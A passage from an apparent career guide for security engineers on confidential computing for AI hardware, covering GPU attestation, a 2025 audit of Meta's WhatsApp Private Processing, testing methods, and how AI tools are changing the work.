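3. The driver moves a pointer to show that the queue has new work.
4. The GPU fetches the commands, runs them and writes a signal to memory when it has finished.

In confidential mode, commands also need protection on their way to the GPU. Gu and colleagues examined the software that lets the processor and GPU share memory addresses. They found that the GPU copies this software's encrypted commands into protected memory and decrypts them before running them. But the channel that sets this up keeps its queue and pointers in unprotected memory, so a malicious host might redirect the GPU to different commands, although signature checks may still stop those commands from running.

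Confidential mode also breaks some ordinary functions. On Asad and Grunseid's machine, NVIDIA's usual timing function could return negative values, so software that tunes itself by timing different options based its choices on useless data. The switches connecting the GPUs could no longer send one message to many GPUs at once. A security engineer who turns the mode on should expect questions about both problems.

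### Working with closed designs

Specialists who have worked on open firmware may find it frustrating that they can't read most of an accelerator's code, but they can still learn a lot about how it works. Gu and colleagues decoded the messages they had intercepted using the codes for 1,588 GPU management commands from NVIDIA's developer kit. They also caused memory errors on purpose to see how the GPU reported them.

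The researchers also acknowledged the limits of this method. They marked the security of CUDA's own data path as unknown and labeled their account of it as speculation. They noticed that Blackwell can start one of its security processors differently from Hopper, so findings about one generation may not apply to the next. Anyone doing this work should record the exact chip, firmware and driver version, and report problems to the vendor before publishing.

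### What changes in judgment

**Fleets.** A check that works well on one machine can be a nuisance on many. Suppose attestation wrongly rejects a good machine once in 10,000 starts. The chance that 10,000 machines all start without a false rejection is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

So almost two out of three training runs of that size would begin with at least one good machine locked out. The operator needs spare machines and a rule about who may override a rejection. If rejections are too easy to override, an attacker will override them as well.

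On 100,000 GPUs, a 3% loss of throughput wastes the work of 3,000 GPUs, which is $90 million of hardware at an assumed $30,000 each. If each training step takes 13% longer, the effect is the same as switching off about 11,500 GPUs. In its advertisement, Anthropic asks for security controls "without impacting training performance." Controls often can't avoid some slowdown, so the engineer has to measure it and explain what protection the controls provide.

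This overhead has to be measured on complete systems. *Scaling Compute* (2026), an interview published by the British research funding agency ARIA, warns that the benefit of improving one component may disappear, or become much larger, across a whole rack. The overhead of a security feature may also disappear or grow at that scale.

Enclave engineers usually distrust the operator's software but rely on the operator to guard the building. Hess and colleagues' threat model included Meta insiders with physical access who might attack the system persistently. The researchers didn't test physical attacks, but they recommended defenses that a security-module designer would recognize, such as numbered seals, switches that cut the power if someone opens the case, and keys that exist only in memory and so are lost when the power is cut.

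They also advised Meta to use AMD processors from the Zen 4 generation onward, because researchers had published cheap voltage attacks on Zen 2 and Zen 3 but not on Zen 4. Two months later, TEE.fail extracted a signing key on the newer Zen 5 by a different method. A state would keep its own attacks secret, so a lack of published attacks is little evidence of what a state can do.

### Reviewing an attested GPU service

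Meta's service is a good example of how an enclave engineer can review a GPU system. The service promises that Meta can't read users' messages while its AI models process them. The engineer breaks this promise into smaller claims and looks for the key, measurement or policy behind each one:

| Claim | What should support it | What the 2025 audit found |
|---|---|---|
| The main processor is a genuine AMD chip with current firmware | A key tied to the chip and its firmware version, with a certificate from AMD | The app relied on the version in the attestation report, which compromised firmware could falsify |
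| The processor loaded the published software | A measurement, which the app compares with a public log run by Cloudflare | The host could supply settings and hardware descriptions that the measurement didn't cover |
| The attestation is fresh | A random number from the user's device | The number was missing |
| The model runs on a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode | The GPU's signed report, NVIDIA's certificates and its reference measurements | The software never requested the report |
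| The machine belongs to Meta | A list of approved processors | The app didn't tie attestations to Meta's machines |

The second claim shows how a correct measurement can mislead. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an insider could have used an unmeasured setting to load extra code that could log every message, and the attestation would still have been valid.

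The fourth claim contains the untested assumption. The software inside the confidential virtual machine switched the GPU to confidential mode with a standard command. Its developers assumed that this was enough, but the command only shows that some device accepted it. Hess and colleagues describe how a Meta engineer could build a device that imitates a confidential GPU, records the data and passes it to a real GPU with confidential mode off. The processor and the software would be genuine, so all the user's checks would pass.

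An engineer can test this by giving the service the wrong hardware, such as a GPU with confidential mode off or a software imitation of a GPU, and checking that the service refuses to start. Trail of Bits believes such negative testing, which checks what happens when a component misbehaves, could have caught many of the audit's 28 findings.

Meta fixed the problem before launch. In the October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the virtual machine checks the GPU's signed report against NVIDIA's reference measurements and shuts down if they don't match. It also accepts only the GPU firmware versions that Meta uses in its data centers.

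The engineer should then review the fix. The reference measurements reach the virtual machine through the host, which the virtual machine is not supposed to trust. This is safe only if the virtual machine verifies NVIDIA's signature on the measurements. The engineer could test the fix with an altered measurement file, an outdated one, and a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has revoked.

A harder problem is that the user's phone checks the software that checks the GPU, not the GPU itself, so the fourth claim can't be stronger than the claims about the processor. An attacker with a stolen processor key could run different software and skip the GPU check, as TEE.fail later demonstrated on other services. That makes the list of approved processors important. Meta now records each processor when it first appears and publishes a hash of its certificate, but Hess and colleagues rated this only a partial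 fix because it doesn't prove that nobody had tampered with the processor before it was recorded.

Other designs have the same dependence. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) also has users rely on the attested service to check the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters, puts the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each server, so a verifier can check it alongside the processor's evidence. Even so, an attacker with a stolen processor key could probably still substitute another GPU's report.

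Finally, the engineer should list the risks the owner has chosen to accept. Meta acknowledges that its Hopper GPUs don't encrypt their memory or the NVLink traffic between them. It argues that the chip's packaging and the speed of these connections make tapping difficult, and that nobody sells equipment to tap NVLink. That is reasonable for now, but such arguments can quickly become outdated, as TEE.fail showed for server memory.

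One person can trace the claims in a few days, but testing them takes much longer. Six consultants spent a total of 12 engineer-weeks on the audit, which left out physical side channels and NVIDIA's firmware.

### Ways to test fit

The best tests produce something an employer or another researcher can check. Reproducing a benchmark is a good start for an enclave engineer. Wang and colleagues ran theirs on a single rented H100 and named the exact machine type and system image. They left Secure Boot off and reported only averages and medians, so a newcomer could add something useful by turning Secure Boot on and measuring the slowest 1% of requests.

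Their results are also easy to misread, and noticing and explaining why teaches more than just reproducing the numbers. With 32 simultaneous requests, the larger model's median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode. With 40 requests, the gap was only 9.7%. The confidential server reached its limit with fewer requests, so the 32-request test compared a full server with one that had room to spare.

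A more ambitious test is to predict a slowdown before measuring it. Asad and Grunseid did this by counting the pieces of work that each step sends to the GPU. The extra time for each piece rose to about 31 microseconds in a group of eight GPUs, far more than on a single GPU, so each new setup needs its own measurement.

People who prefer code can contribute to Caliptra, OpenTitan or nvTrust, NVIDIA's open-source attestation tools. Negative tests are a good first contribution because they are small and newcomers learn what a verifier relies on by writing them. A side-channel researcher could apply for a grant from the Confidential Computing Consortium, which funded two of 35 proposals in its latest round and plans another round.

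Reviewing a draft standard suits experienced specialists. The SL5 draft has open questions about tamper protection and combined operations that smart-card and chip engineers are well placed to answer. A good comment would name one requirement, describe an attack it would not stop and suggest a test. Specialists can also respond to government consultations, as the Confidential Computing Consortium did in Britain when it asked for a common attestation format across AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA.

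### Cautions about fit and harm

In a career review, 80,000 Hours recommends using AI hardware expertise in policy and governance, and says this path should be a "top contender" for people who already have that expertise. It is much less sure about people who would have to start from scratch, because the most useful knowledge takes years of study or work with hardware. The review's author, Erich Grunewald, discloses that he works at IAPS, a policy institute in this field. Because the review focuses on policy and governance, its advice applies less directly to someone who wants to secure an AI company's servers.

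It says most people probably won't be a good fit. The work requires strong quantitative and technical skills, and it isn't always clear what needs doing. Someone who needs a stable specification and a settled career path may be happier at an established chip maker.

The review also warns that this work can do harm:

- Restricting access to chips could raise international tensions or concentrate power.
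- Better or cheaper chips could speed up AI development.
- Bad actors could exploit systems that monitor how people use chips.
- Monitoring could invade people's privacy.

Security engineers face similar trade-offs. Faster confidential computing protects model weights, but also makes powerful models easier to deploy in more places. 80,000 Hours suggests discussing such effects with policy specialists before committing to a project. It also warns that a high industry salary can make it hard to leave for lower-paid policy work, and suggests saving more than usual or donating anything above a set amount.

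### What AI tools do to the value of these skills

AI tools are greatly reducing the labor that some of this work requires. In 2026, AI models found the 18-year-old UEFI flaw and helped OpenAI design its Jalapeño chip. They can also write machine-checked proofs that a program meets a precise specification, which used to take specialists years. Engineers whose main skill is spotting common memory errors in source code or writing routine chip tests can expect more competition from these tools.

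The same tools also create work, because more discoveries mean more updates to test and install and more old versions that a verifier has to reject. Attackers will have the tools too. At the 2026 Confidential Computing Summit, Anthropic's Jason Clinton gave a personal estimate that defenders had seven to ten months before a model with downloadable weights could carry out advanced hacking on its own.

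Proofs make it more important to choose the right specification. At the same summit, Amazon's Matt Wilson argued that customers should demand rigorous proof that software is sound, since all attestation ultimately depends on software. But a proof covers only the properties in its specification. Even if Meta's developers had proved that their code checked AMD's certificates correctly, the GPU would still have gone unchecked. Proofs also rest on assumptions about hardware, and physical attacks can violate those assumptions.

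AI tools will probably change daily work most for firmware reviewers and chip verification engineers, who should learn to direct the tools and check the results. Enclave engineers will still have to decide which claims need evidence. Smart-card designers and side-channel researchers who work with physical equipment seem the least exposed, because a model can suggest where to put a probe, but somebody has to build the setup and make it work. This evidence comes from individual cases, not measurements of how much work the tools replace, and it could change within a year or two.
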